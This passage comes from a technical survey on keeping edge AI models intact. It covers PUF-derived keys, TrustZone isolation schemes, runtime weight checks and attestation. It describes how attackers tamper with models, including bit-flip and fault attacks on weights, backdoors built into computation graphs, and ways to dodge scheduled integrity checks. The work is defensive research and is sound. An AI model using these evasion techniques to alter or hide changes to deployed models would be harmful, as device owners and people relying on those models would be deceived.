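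In tests, the PUF recovered a 512-bit key correctly a million times in a row. An earlier study of a similar design varied the temperature only between 10 and 50 °C, a narrower range than many outdoor devices need. The security functions added less than 1% to the start-up time, but 82% of the start-up time was spent copying data from the SD card. The same security work would take up a larger share of the start-up time on a microcontroller that starts in a tenth of a second.

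Enrolment took about 29 minutes per device, most of it spent finding stable measurements. A factory that enrols 1,000 devices at a time would need 20 days for a million. Stopping when the key fails is safer for secrecy, but a hot day or someone who damages the helper data on the card can then put the device out of service. Sisinni and colleagues do not claim that the helper data withstands physical attacks, and they propose signing it in future so that the device can tell tampering from ageing.

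### Attacks that learn a PUF's behaviour

Machine learning mainly threatens PUFs that prove a device's identity by responding to questions, called challenges, although reviews often list it as a threat to PUFs in general. This method uses a strong PUF, which can respond to a huge number of different challenges. The manufacturer records some challenges and responses before the device ships, and a server later sends one of the recorded challenges and checks the response. A weak PUF has only one or a few responses, which stay inside the chip and become a key. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the number of challenges, not to security.

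The classic strong PUF is the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race along paths set by the challenge and the answer records which one wins. The difference in their arrival times is roughly the sum of small delay differences at each stage, so a learning algorithm has only about one number per stage to estimate. An attacker who collects enough challenges and answers from the network can train a model to predict new answers and then impersonate the device. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) notes that neural networks have also learned to predict several more complicated versions, and that a large number of challenges does not make a PUF unpredictable.

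An attacker has no data for training a model of an SRAM PUF that supplies an internal key, because the raw response never leaves the chip and there is no stream of new challenges. The main risks are unbalanced cells, leaky or altered helper data, an open debug port, and laboratory attacks. Kietzmann and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers used a focused ion beam to copy the SRAM pattern of a common IoT chip.

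Kietzmann and colleagues also cite one exception, an attack that trained a model on the helper data of PUFs with many inputs. Deriving a key from one of these strong PUFs can therefore reintroduce the risk of machine-learning attacks.

Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi correctly distinguish weak from strong PUFs, but then describe learning attacks as a problem for PUFs in general. They also discuss algorithms that identify a memory chip's manufacturer or tell a new chip from a worn one, which is a different task from predicting a key. In their comparison table, they rate an FPGA ring-oscillator PUF "Strong (ML-resistant identity)" for model integrity and PUFs in ordinary silicon "Moderate–Strong". But they class both ring-oscillator and SRAM PUFs as weak PUFs, which mostly avoid learning attacks in the same way, so resistance to learning is no reason to rate one above the other.

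## Running the model or its checks in an isolated part of the processor

A PUF can keep a key safe from a thief who copies the flash, but not from malicious software that takes over the code using the key. Models are likewise exposed to malicious software once secure boot has finished. A TEE addresses this by giving some of the code its own memory, which other software cannot read or write. Arm's version, TrustZone, works differently on microcontrollers and on larger processors.

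### TrustZone on microcontrollers

On a microcontroller, TrustZone (formally the Armv8-M Security Extension) divides memory by address. Secure World code can read and write all memory, while Normal World code can use only non-secure memory. If Normal World code tries to use anything else, the processor raises a fault (Arm, 2025). The processor is in the Secure World when it runs code from secure memory and in the Normal World otherwise (Arm, 2025).

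Normal World programs can call Secure World functions directly, but only at fixed entry points. Each entry point lies in a specially marked region and starts with a particular instruction. A jump to any other secure address causes a fault, so an attacker can't skip the checks at the start of a function. The two worlds share most of the processor's registers, so a Secure World function has to clear secrets out of them before it returns. When a caller passes a memory address, the function also has to check that the caller is allowed to access that address. Otherwise an attacker could use a harmless function to overwrite the stored hash of the model with the function's output.

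Each world also separates privileged code, such as the core of an operating system, from unprivileged code. In the first version of the architecture, which Device A's Cortex-M33 uses, an attacker who controls privileged code in the Normal World and unprivileged code in the Secure World gains privileged access to the Secure World. Arm corrected this in Armv8.1-M. On Device A, an attacker who already controls the ordinary software may therefore need only one exploitable bug in Secure World code to reach all the keys and hashes there, which is a good reason to keep that code small.

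### TrustZone on larger processors

Larger Arm processors have two separate sets of physical addresses. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020) suggests thinking of the difference as one extra address bit, which Normal World software cannot set. To switch worlds, a program executes a special instruction that hands control to the secure monitor, the most privileged code on the chip. The monitor saves one world's registers, restores the other's and completes the switch. The Secure World typically runs a small operating system, such as the open-source OP-TEE, which hosts programs called trusted applications.

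The processor labels each memory access as secure or non-secure, but other hardware has to enforce the label. For main memory, a controller does this using a short list of secure regions. One of Arm's controllers supports up to nine regions. The Raspberry Pi 5 seems to lack such a controller. Graphics processors and other parts that read memory without going through the main processor also need access limits. A chip designer can restrict each of them to one set of addresses or route its memory accesses through a translation unit that Secure World software controls.

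Secure memory is usually scarce because manufacturers reserve it at start-up and size it for keys and small services. Kiri and colleagues gave the Secure World 64 KB on Device A. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?*, Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has 80 MB of secure memory by default. Device B's language model is 24 times that size.

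### Four places to put the model

| Design | What runs in the Secure World | Integrity if an attacker controls the ordinary software | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside | Nothing | None after the last check | The attacker can change weights, code and answers |
| Everything inside | The inference program, with all the weights | Strong until the answer leaves the Secure World | Memory, a lot of trusted code, usually no accelerator |
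| Split model | A few layers and the code that runs them | Only for the layers inside | The attacker can change the other layers |
| Small checker | A hash function and the expected hash | Detects a change present during a check | The check-to-use gap |

Running everything outside the isolated part of the processor is the fastest and simplest option, and it is reasonable when the threat statement excludes malicious software, as Device B's effectively does.

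Putting everything inside the isolated part gives the clearest guarantee, but Kiri and colleagues could not run this version on Device A because the decrypted classifier did not fit in the memory they had set aside. An owner could assign more memory or avoid the decrypted copy, which was needed only because the design kept the weights secret. An owner who needs only integrity could leave unencrypted weights in secure flash, where the Normal World cannot overwrite them, and use working memory only for intermediate results. The size of the trusted code is a stronger objection to this version. The inference program and its surrounding code total 34,865 lines, and a bug in any of them could expose the rest of Device A's Secure World.

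Split designs run a few layers inside the Secure World and the others at full speed outside it. Oesch and colleagues recommend choosing the inside layers according to what is secret and what the attacker already knows, not by which take the fewest resources to protect. They cite TEESlice, a project that showed how an attacker can exploit the public model from which a private one was derived. This advice concerns secrecy. Split designs have a more basic weakness for integrity, because changing a layer outside the Secure World can change the final answer, however well the inside layers are protected.

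One design reverses the priorities. Slalom, which Oesch and colleagues also discuss, lets an untrusted accelerator do the heavy arithmetic while the TEE checks the results. Checking can be much cheaper than computing. Suppose a layer multiplies a fixed table of weights W by an input x, and the accelerator returns y. The TEE keeps a secret random vector r and the product rW, which it worked out in advance from the approved weights. It then tests whether

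r · y = (rW) · x

With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the test takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million, and a wrong y is very unlikely to pass. The accelerator has access to the weights, which does not matter if they are public. Kiri and colleagues consider the added computation in such schemes too heavy for power-constrained devices, so the approach suits larger boards better than Device A.

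A small checker needs no inference code in the Secure World and works for a model of any size. *SMARM+* (2026) checks microcontroller software this way, keeping the keys and the state of the check in the Secure World and treating everything in the Normal World as hostile. The checked memory remains in the Normal World, however, so repeated checks shorten the check-to-use gap but don't close it.

### VECODI: locking the model between check and use

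Kiri and colleagues close the gap on Device A by locking the checked memory. Their system, VECODI, keeps the model and the inference code in memory that normally belongs to the Normal World, and a small amount of Secure World code changes the markings on that memory as needed. The life cycle has five steps:

1. Provision. In a trusted setting such as a factory, the Secure World stores a hash that covers the inference code, its starting point and the model. It also stores the model provider's public key and a key for decrypting the private part of the model, if there is one.
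2. Authorise. The provider signs a permission that names a user and a maximum number of inferences. The Secure World checks the signature and records the permission.
3. Create. An ordinary program asks the Secure World to prepare the model. The Secure World recomputes the hash and refuses to continue if it differs from the stored one. If it matches, the Secure World marks the code and model as secure and decrypts the private part into working memory that it has also marked as secure.
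4. Execute. The user sends a signed request with a counter. The Secure World checks the signature, the counter and the limit, then switches off interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task for another. It marks the code and model as non-secure and starts the inference code. Afterwards it erases the code's temporary data, marks the memory as secure again and switches interrupts back on.
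5. Destroy. The Secure World erases the private weights and returns the memory to the Normal World.

Making the memory non-secure just as the model runs protects the Secure World, because code in non-secure memory does not have Secure World rights. If the inference library ran from secure memory, a bug in it could expose the device's keys. The chip has only one processor core, so with interrupts off no other program can run until the inference ends. Other parts of the chip could still write to memory directly, so the design also needs a controller that blocks them. Device A has one, but on a TrustZone chip without one, these writes could bypass the lock.

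In the published pseudocode for Create, the Secure World hashes the model before it marks the memory as secure, and it switches off interrupts only in Execute. *SMARM+* points out that the Normal World can interrupt Secure World code unless that code prevents it. Malicious code that runs during an interrupt might then change the model after it is hashed but before the memory is secure. An implementer can avoid this by marking the memory as secure before hashing or by switching off interrupts throughout Create.

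The Secure World can also produce a proof of execution, a signed statement that particular code ran to the end and gave a particular result. The proof covers the inference code, the counter, the model's identifier, the settings and the output. The inference code reads the camera itself, so a verifier can check, without seeing the picture, that the result came from the device's own sensor.

Kiri and colleagues measured the following on Device A, averaging 100 runs for the inference time:

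| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Secure World code with everything inside | 34,865 lines |
| Secure World code with VECODI | 1,523 lines |
| Inference in the Normal World, without VECODI's isolation | 1,160.93 ms |
| Inference with VECODI | 1,161.76 ms |
| Create, with 5 KB of private weights | 19.32 ms |
| Create, with 39.5 KB of private weights | 76.57 ms |
| Destroy | 0.45 to 2.64 ms |
| Signed proof | 230.38 ms |

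The 95.6% cut in trusted code is the most valuable result because the remaining code stays the same size for any model or sensor. That size appears to include only the code for the calls a running device uses. Trusted Firmware-M, which supplies the cryptography, adds to the code an owner has to trust.

The added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, is almost entirely due to the isolation. The baseline is a program in the Normal World, because the version with everything inside the isolated part did not fit. Each run also requires a signature check on the user's request, which would take far longer than 0.83 milliseconds on this chip, where the Authorise call takes 457 milliseconds. The baseline program authenticates requests too, so the check is probably in both totals or in neither. Preparing the model, running it once and signing a proof adds about 308 milliseconds, or 27%, to the unprotected time,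 mostly for the signature. A device that prepares the model once a day and needs no proofs would have almost no added delay.

An owner who needs only integrity can leave the private part empty. Creation time grew by about 1.7 milliseconds per kilobyte of private weights, which suggests roughly 11 milliseconds with no private weights. This version closely fits the threat statement for Device A. The hash in the Secure World reveals a swapped or old model, and the lock stops ordinary software from changing the weights afterwards.

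Kiri and colleagues tried one attack of each type they expected. The hardware blocked attempts to read the private weights and to overwrite the code, and the Secure World refused a replayed request, a request over the limit and a forged model identifier. These tests show the prototype works as designed, though five attempts provide little evidence about hidden bugs.

The main practical drawback is that interrupts stay off for more than a second at a time. A door camera can probably tolerate that, but a device that also controls a motor or has to answer radio messages promptly cannot. Kiri and colleagues suggest allowing interrupts by protecting the program and the table of interrupt handlers from changes, but they have not built this. Malicious software can also never request an inference, since the design is not meant to prevent denial of service.

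### WebAssembly inside TrustZone on a Jetson

Larger boards have enough memory to run the whole model inside the isolated part, but existing programs rarely run there without changes. OP-TEE lacks the standard C library, and a trusted application cannot start more threads, so it uses one processor core at a time. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid rewriting each model by using WebAssembly, a portable program format that a small runtime translates for the processor. They tested it on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and cameras.

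A conversion tool turns the model into C code, which a compiler turns into WebAssembly. The distributor signs and encrypts the result. On the device, a Normal World program passes the encrypted file to a trusted application. The application checks the signature, decrypts the file with a key derived from the chip's fuses, and runs it. The device does not need a network connection.

The team timed MobileNetV2, an image classifier, over 500 runs in each setting. They also ran PolyBench, a set of numerical programs. The table gives each mean time as a multiple of the time for ordinary compiled code under Linux.

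| Setting | MobileNetV2 | PolyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, compiled code | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OP-TEE, compiled code | Too large to load | 1.03 |
| Linux, WebAssembly | 1.92 | 1.24 |
| OP-TEE, WebAssembly | 2.03 | 1.25 |

The ratios are safer to use than the times. The paper gives MobileNetV2's times in microseconds, but one core would have to do more than a trillion multiplications a second to reach them, so the unit is probably milliseconds.

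Vandenberghe and colleagues report an overhead of 6% for moving WebAssembly code from Linux into OP-TEE and 22% for using WebAssembly instead of compiled code inside OP-TEE, measured on PolyBench. Neither figure measures how much a classifier slows down. MobileNetV2 took twice as long in WebAssembly inside OP-TEE as it did as compiled code under Linux, and nearly all of the difference came from WebAssembly, not from TrustZone. These runs left out the signature check and decryption, and decryption time grew in proportion to file size.

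The compiled version of MobileNetV2 was 14.9 MB, too large for OP-TEE to load. The WebAssembly version ran because its runtime takes memory from outside the application's own allowance, leaving less memory for other trusted applications. The system does not support graphics processors, and the conversion tool handles only about half the operations in ONNX, the model format it reads.

Vandenberghe and colleagues aimed to keep the model secret, but their design also protects its integrity. The signature and authenticated encryption let the trusted application reject an altered file, and the Normal World cannot write to the model once it is in the Secure World. The published procedure has no version check, so an old model with a valid signature would presumably still load.

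### Language models in the Secure World

Language models make the shortage of secure memory much worse. The protected regions must be continuous blocks, but a busy system's free memory is scattered, so setting aside a large block is slow. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay on a NanoPC-T6 board with 16 GB of memory. Setting aside 8 GB in one block took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary request. Keeping the memory reserved avoids the wait but leaves less for other programs, which cut the speed of a database on the same board by 43%.

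Accelerators matter even more. With an 8-billion-weight model, the computation before the first word of an answer took 30.06 seconds on the main processor and 1.94 seconds on the neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for model arithmetic. Device makers usually leave the NPU under the Normal World's control.

Two recent systems bring the NPU inside the boundary. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) runs llama.cpp in the Secure World of an Orange Pi board, and its tests include Qwen2.5-3B, the model on Device B. The Secure World holds only the part of the NPU driver that launches jobs, about 1,000 of roughly 60,000 lines of code, while scheduling and power management stay outside. The system loads and decrypts the weights for later layers while earlier ones are running, which hides much of the delay.

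Wu and colleagues block the Normal World from ordinary memory using the tables that processors use to separate virtual machines, so the protected memory does not have to be one continuous block. The operating system can reclaim it when other programs need it. The same tables lock the NPU and its driver during a protected job. This does not get around Device B's missing memory controller, because the design keeps its most trusted code in TrustZone's secure memory, which the Pi 5 cannot protect.

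| System | Board | Stated goal | Accelerator | Cost compared with an unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiri and colleagues | Device A | Secret weights, provable results | None | 0.07% per inference, plus 230 ms for a proof |
| Vandenberghe and colleagues | Jetson AGX Orin | Secret weights | None | Twice the time |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues | Orange Pi | Secret weights | NPU | First word 5.2% to 28.3% later, then 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
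| Wu and colleagues | NanoPC-T6 | Secret and unaltered weights, inputs and outputs | NPU | 0.6% to 6.3% slower after the first word |

The overheads were measured with different models and baselines, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. They show that a board with an NPU can run a protected language model with a modest loss of speed, if someone has done the engineering for that particular chip.

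### Secrecy is not integrity

Most of this research is about preventing model theft. Kiri and colleagues compare VECODI with four earlier TrustZone systems and find that all four protect the weights from direct theft but none lets a verifier detect a false result. The comparison's criteria are the goals they set for VECODI, so it was likely to favour their system, but the earlier systems do lack a way to detect false results. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes one exception, SecDeep, which also protects the integrity of the model and the software that runs it. SecDeep permanently assigns the accelerators to the Secure World, and Wang, Shi and colleagues object that this restricts what ordinary programs can do with them.

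A design that seems to protect the whole model can still fail if it uses an accelerator outside the boundary. If the Normal World's driver controls the accelerator, malicious software can supply different weights or alter the results before the Secure World receives them, unless the Secure World checks the arithmetic as Slalom does.

The model's answer can also be altered after it leaves the isolated part of the processor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot stop an attacker from changing what a Normal World program sends or receives. On Device A, malicious software could still change VECODI's result before it reaches the door lock, unless the lock or its controller checks the signed proof.

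### What physical attacks can reach

All four systems exclude physical attacks from their claims. Published attacks on TEEs fall into three groups by the access they need.

Some fault attacks need only software. Plundervolt used the processor's power-management controls to cause errors inside Intel's SGX, another TEE, as CLKSCREW did in TrustZone. This matters for designs that leave such controls in the Normal World. The design by Wang, Shi and colleagues, for example, lets the untrusted driver set the NPU's frequency, so an evaluator should test whether an extreme setting can corrupt a protected job on that chip.

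Other attacks need access to the connection between the processor and its memory. Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude two from 2026, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which place a small device on that connection. Both targeted servers. Small boards normally have soldered memory chips, which makes the connection harder to reach. However, TrustZone does not require the memory to be encrypted, and Arm warns that memory outside the main chip is easier to read or modify. Someone who reaches the connection could therefore change the weights of a language model in the Secure World.

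Device A keeps its memory on the chip, so its main exposure is to faults. Kiri and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi on using several glitches to defeat the protections of microcontrollers with TrustZone. A single well-timed fault can also corrupt a calculation without crossing the TrustZone boundary. The laser in Dumont and colleagues' experiment changed weights as the processor read them from flash, and marking that flash as secure would not have prevented this. TrustZone protects Device A well against malicious software, but nobody should count it as a defence against a thief with fault-injection equipment unless a laboratory has tested that chip against such attacks.

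## Checking the weights while the model is in use

VECODI closes the check-to-use gap on Device A by locking the weights, which works only where trusted code can block everything else on the chip from accessing the memory. Device B has no such lock, so its owner can narrow the gap only by rechecking the weights while the model runs.

### How long the gap lasts

A check at load time verifies the weights only at that moment. *BadEngram* (2026), a paper on backdoors in language models, provides a verifier for signed manifests and lists changes made after verification among the attacks the verifier cannot detect.

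On a device that restarts once a month, the gap lasts up to 30 days. In that time, Device B could give about 118,000 answers at 22 seconds each, and Device A could classify 2.2 million images. If the attack comes at a random moment, the altered weights stay in use for 15 days on average. The bit-flip attack by Abumandour and colleagues took about half a minute after preparation.

### Rehashing all the weights

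The simplest remedy is to repeat the start-up check at intervals. Each time, trusted code hashes the weights in memory and compares the result with the approved hash. This detects any change that is present when the code reads the altered bytes.

On Device A, the hash takes about 46 milliseconds, so checking before every inference adds 4% to the inference time. On Device B, one processor core would take about 6 seconds to hash 1.93 GB, assuming it hashes at the rate of an older Arm board. An hourly check would use less than 0.2% of that core's time, but a check before every answer would lengthen the wait by up to 29%.

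The hash has to cover the copy of the weights that the model uses. When llama.cpp maps the model file into memory, it normally shares the cached pages with any program that reads the file, so hashing the file checks the right bytes. If llama.cpp makes its own copy, for instance to rearrange the weights for faster arithmetic, hashing the file does not detect changes to that copy.

With hourly checks, altered weights stay in use for 30 minutes on average, or about 80 answers, and for up to an hour. An attacker who knows the schedule and controls the ordinary software can avoid detection by restoring the original weights just before each check. Random check times make that harder. No schedule helps against a fault that changes a weight only as the processor reads it, because the stored copy stays correct.

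Velčický and colleagues suggest choosing the interval between checks according to how long an attack takes. They assume that Rowhammer flips 0.31 bits per second, estimate that one attack on their protected model would take more than 11 seconds, and conclude that a check every 1,000 inferences is enough. They seem to have multiplied the 36 flips needed by 0.31 instead of dividing, which would give about two minutes. But the assumed rate is out of date. Abumandour and colleagues flipped about 130 bits in a language model in at most 32 seconds, though they did not choose the bits in advance. An interval based on Rowhammer's speed also does not protect against malicious software that can write to the weights directly, because that takes only a fraction of a second.

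### Checksums over groups of weights

A hash of the whole model gives one answer after reading everything, and a mismatch does not show where the damage is. Smaller checksums let the device test each group of weights as it fetches them. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed one for 8-bit weights:

1. Divide each layer into groups of, say, 512 weights that lie far apart in memory.
2. Use a secret key to decide whether to add or subtract each weight, and compute the sum M for the group.
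3. Keep two bits: whether M/128, rounded down, is odd, and whether M/256, rounded down, is odd. Store them in on-chip memory.
4. Recompute the two bits whenever the device loads the group, and compare.
5. If they differ, set every weight in the group to zero.

Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value by 128, so it always changes the first of these bits. For example, if M is 300, M/128 rounds down to 2, which is even. A flip that lowers M to 172 makes the rounded result 1, which is odd. Flipping the lowest bit changes M only to 299 or 301, so the checksum stays the same.

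For the image classifier ResNet-18, the checksums took up 5.6 KB and added 1.8% to the inference time on a simulated Arm processor, compared with 36.4 KB and 9.7% for a conventional error-detecting code. Ten chosen bit flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%. The checksums caught 9.6 of the ten on average, and zeroing the flagged groups of weights brought accuracy back to 60.7%, which might be enough to keep a device usable until it can reload the model.

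Two flips in one group cancel out if one raises the sum by 128 and the other lowers it by 128. The secret key and the scattered groups stop an attacker from arranging this. An attacker can also avoid the top bits, but Li and colleagues estimate that this takes about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage to a small classifier. They propose a third checksum bit to catch flips in the second-highest position.

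*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) reduces the overhead further by checking only the layers that a bit-flip attack is most likely to target. It ranks layers by how much a change of sign in their most sensitive weights would hurt the model, then computes an 8-bit hash of each chosen layer in a secret order. The hash always detects a change to one weight and misses changes to two or more with a probability of 1 in 256. Checking one to five layers per model detected all 50 attacks on each of six classifiers, using at most 1.3 KB of storage and 1.8 milliseconds on an embedded Arm board.

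However, the attacker in these tests chose bits in the usual way and did not try to avoid the checked layers. In the classifier ResNet-34, the method checks 3 of 37 layers and misses changes to any of the others. Abumandour and colleagues later pointed out that defences of this kind concentrate on the weights that earlier attacks tended to change. Their own attack instead targets the few high-precision constants stored beside those weights.

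Group checksums make little sense on Device A. If its classifier uses 8-bit weights, checksums for groups of 64 weights would need about 300 bytes of protected storage. A SHA-256 hash needs only 32 bytes, detects a change to any bit and is fast enough.

### Checking a random sample of layers

Language models are so large that a full check is slow. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks a few randomly chosen layers at a time. It is designed to stop a reseller from running unauthorised models on a vendor's hardware, so it looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the vendor's model, instead of comparing exact bytes.

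The vendor prepares the model in advance:

1. It runs 64 sample texts through the model and saves the numbers that enter each layer.
2. It assigns each layer a secret string of bits, about 20 on average, with fewer for layers where a change would do more harm to the model's quality.
3. It adjusts the layer's weights slightly until the layer's output, multiplied by a secret matrix, gives those bits. It does this before compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits and again afterwards, because compression disturbs the watermark.

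The saved inputs let the device test any layer without running the ones before it. While the model is in use, a round of checking works like this:

1. A timer inside the TEE requests a check, by default after every 100 tokens of output.
2. The TEE picks layers at random, for instance 4 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B, and copies them into protected memory.
3. It runs each layer on 16 saved inputs and extracts the bits.
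4. If a single bit is wrong, it raises an alert and resets the device.

A hypervisor, which is software with more authority than the operating system, stops the model if the layers do not arrive in time. It also watches the memory pages the model uses, so that an attacker cannot submit the genuine model for checking while running another.

The team tested six models on an eight-core Arm board with 16 GB of memory. The checks ran in a protected virtual machine with 512 MB.

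| Measure | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Added time per token with AttestLLM | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Added energy per token with AttestLLM | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Added time with the whole model run in the TEE, piece by piece | 472.8% | 626.3% |
| Average loss of accuracy from the watermark | 0.09% | 0.15% |

Every layer of the watermarked models passed, and no layer of the same models without a watermark did. The team then retrained 4 of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on other data, and only those four failed. When they retrained the whole model, every layer failed, although about 85% of the watermark bits still matched. Since retraining the whole model changed only about three of the 20 bits in each layer, a single flipped weight bit might well leave all 20 intact, but the experiments did not test such a small change.

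To check integrity, an owner can keep the random selection and replace the watermark with a SHA-256 hash of each layer. This catches single bit flips, does not change the weights and needs 32 bytes per layer. But Zhang and colleagues also assume a trustworthy operating system, so their results do not apply to an attacker who controls it, such as the one in the threat statement for Device A.

### How many rounds it takes to find a change

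If a model has N layers, an attacker has altered t of them and each round checks k, the chance that one round misses them all is

p = C(N − t, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. After r rounds the chance is p<sup>r</sup>, provided the change stays in place and the check on a selected layer always detects it.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with 4 altered layers out of 32 and 4 checked per round. One round misses them with probability 0.57, and ten rounds with probability 0.0035. But an attacker needs to alter only one layer, since a few flipped bits can ruin a model. Each round then misses the altered layer with probability 28/32, or 0.875, and the attacker escapes ten rounds 26% of the time. Detection with 99% probability takes 35 rounds, because the number of rounds r must satisfy 0.875<sup>r</sup> ≤ 0.01, which gives r ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.875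 = 34.5.

Device B's language model has 36 layers, which raises the number to 40. The table assumes that four layers are checked per round.

| Altered layers out of 36 | Chance that one round misses them | Rounds for 99% detection | Time at one round per minute | Time at one round per 22-second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 40 | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 0.787 | 20 | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |
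| 4 | 0.611 | 10 | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 18 | 0.052 | 2 | 2 minutes | 44 seconds |
| 36 | 0 | 1 | 1 minute | 22 seconds |

The last column assumes that the board answers questions continuously. If it answers 20 a day and checks once per answer, it needs two days to find one altered layer with 99% probability.

Sampling saves less work than it seems to. Forty rounds of four layers make 160 layer checks, more than four times the number of layers in the model. With the same amount of hashing as one round per minute, Device B could rehash the whole model every nine minutes and find any lasting change within about that time. Sampling still has the advantages that each round takes about 0.7 seconds of hashing, compared with 6 for a full rehash, and that it usually detects replacement of the whole model sooner.

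Checking the layers in a random order without repeats keeps the rounds short and avoids most of the delay in detecting changes. Each pass through the model then takes nine rounds, and a lasting change cannot survive more than 17 rounds, even if the attacker makes it just after the layer was checked. However, an attacker who can see which layers have been checked knows that they will not be checked again until the next pass, whereas fully random selection could pick them again in any round.

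### Encodings that expose flipped bits

Another approach encodes the weights so that most bit flips produce an invalid value. DeepNcode, an encoding by Velčický and colleagues, turns each 4-bit weight into a pattern of 7 to 9 bits and each 8-bit weight into a pattern of 12 to 14. Any two valid patterns differ in at least three bits, so one or two flips in a weight always produce an invalid pattern, which the decoder can detect.

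Most attacks flip the top bit, so the encoding also uses patterns that differ in many bits for values that differ only in the top one. Changing a 4-bit weight from 5 to −3 normally takes one flip, but with the 7-bit patterns it takes seven.

The encoding increases the size of a 4-bit model by 75% to 125% and that of an 8-bit model by 50% to 75%. Decoding before every inference added about 37% to the running time of a small classifier on a desktop computer. The reported attacks needed about 7 times as many bit flips on 4-bit models and 12 times as many on 8-bit models, but these figures come from translating attacks on unprotected models into the new patterns. An attacker who plans for the encoding could look for changes that take only three or four flips per weight, so the guaranteed gain is smaller. The code also has no secret key, so software that can write to memory can write valid patterns.

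Newer designs hide the check inside the weights and add a key. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) compute an error-correcting code over the top bits of the most sensitive layers and hide the extra bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive ones. This needs no additional memory, but once the code covers about 48% of the model, the less sensitive layers have no room left and further extra bits have to go into the protected layers.

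A secret key determines which weights the error-correcting code groups together. When Rahaman and colleagues grouped neighbouring weights in a ResNet-18 classifier, 500 chosen bit flips put more errors in 22 groups than the code could correct, and accuracy fell to 10.1%. With the secret grouping, the same flips put at most three errors in any group. The code corrected them all, and accuracy was 94.9%. In a larger classification task, the code again repaired every protected group, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the flips had also damaged weights in the 90% of the model that the code did not cover.

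The team also designed a circuit that checks blocks of 16 weights on their way to an accelerator. It detects every single-bit flip, adds 0.41% to the chip's area and does not slow the accelerator. It is weaker against an attacker who can write any bits, because the code is linear. Adding one valid pattern to another gives a third, and the key does not prevent this. The attacker could therefore change at least five bits in a block together and still pass the check.

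*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes that weakness by using a cryptographic check instead. It hides a 36-bit keyed check in each 256-byte unit of 4-bit weights, and each check also depends on the units before it. The accelerator may start calculating with a unit once that unit and the next have passed their checks, but no result leaves the chip until a 128-bit tag on the whole 8 KB segment has passed. This narrows the gap to the time the data spends inside the chip.

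In simulation, SILK added 0.41% to the time needed to read all the weights of a 0.5-billion-weight model, compared with 1.19% to 1.95% for two designs that store separate MACs. It added 0.2% to the model's size, and the models' scores for predicting text worsened by less than 0.4% on average. The circuit and its memory took up a quarter as much space as the small accelerator they served. Qi and colleagues do not consider physical attacks or malicious models that the owner has approved.

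Both designs change the lowest bits of the weights, so the owner has to add the checks before signing the model. Both also need new circuits to check every read at full speed, which rules them out for Devices A and B. A buyer choosing a future chip could ask for either design.

### What has to protect the checker

An attacker who can alter the weights may also be able to alter the code that checks them. On Device A, the Secure World can hold both the checker and the expected hash. The checker also needs a timer that the ordinary software cannot stop, and a way to act on a mismatch. If it only sends a warning through the ordinary program, an attacker can suppress the warning.

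The reference values need different protection depending on the method. A SHA-256 hash can be public, as long as nobody can replace it. RADAR's key and groupings must also stay secret, because an attacker who knows them can choose flips that cancel out. Li and colleagues use a 16-bit key per layer, which has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone who obtains the stored checksums can easily try them all. Velčický and colleagues add that one extra fault, aimed at the checksum, can defeat the scheme if the checksum is not in protected memory.

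The check also has to cover the computation graph, the list of operations that the device performs. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes backdoors that an attacker builds into this graph without changing any weights, and recommends hashing or signing the entire graph. On Device B, llama.cpp builds the graph from its own code and the settings in the model file, so the owner has to check the program and the settings too.

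Device B has no protected place for the checker. Starting the checker from the signed boot image ensures that it begins in a trustworthy state, but malicious software that later takes over Linux could disable it. A hypervisor that keeps its own memory inaccessible to Linux might protect the checker, though the owner would have to build and test it for this board. The threat statement in which someone borrows the board for a day includes no malicious software, and a hash tree already covers the card, so repeated checks would add little beyond catching accidental memory errors.

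### Weights in an accelerator's own memory

Some accelerators have their own memory, and the main processor copies the weights there before inference. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that if the main processor hashes the model before copying it, an attacker can alter the weights on the way to a graphics processor, after the hash has been checked. They propose computing the hash on the graphics processor itself, over the copy it will use. They organise the hashes as a tree, so that when part of the model changes, only that part needs rehashing.

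This puts the check in the right place, but a malicious driver could run a different program and report the expected hash. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as features that must wait for Intel's technology for extending a TEE to attached devices. They developed the design with models over 100 GB in mind, but say it also supports small devices with integrated graphics processors.

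The same problem arises if the owner of Device B adds an accelerator card with its own memory. Reading the weights back from the card and hashing them on the main processor would reveal accidental damage, but a malicious driver could return a clean copy. Unless the card can check its own memory and sign the result, a comparison should count the weights as unchecked once they leave the main processor.

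## Proving to someone else which model is running

The results of every check described so far stay on the device. The owner of a thousand door cameras sees only whether each camera responds, and a lock that opens when a camera recognises someone receives no evidence of which model recognised them. Attestation supplies that evidence. Its value depends on when the device took its measurements and on what the other party does with them.

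### Measured boot

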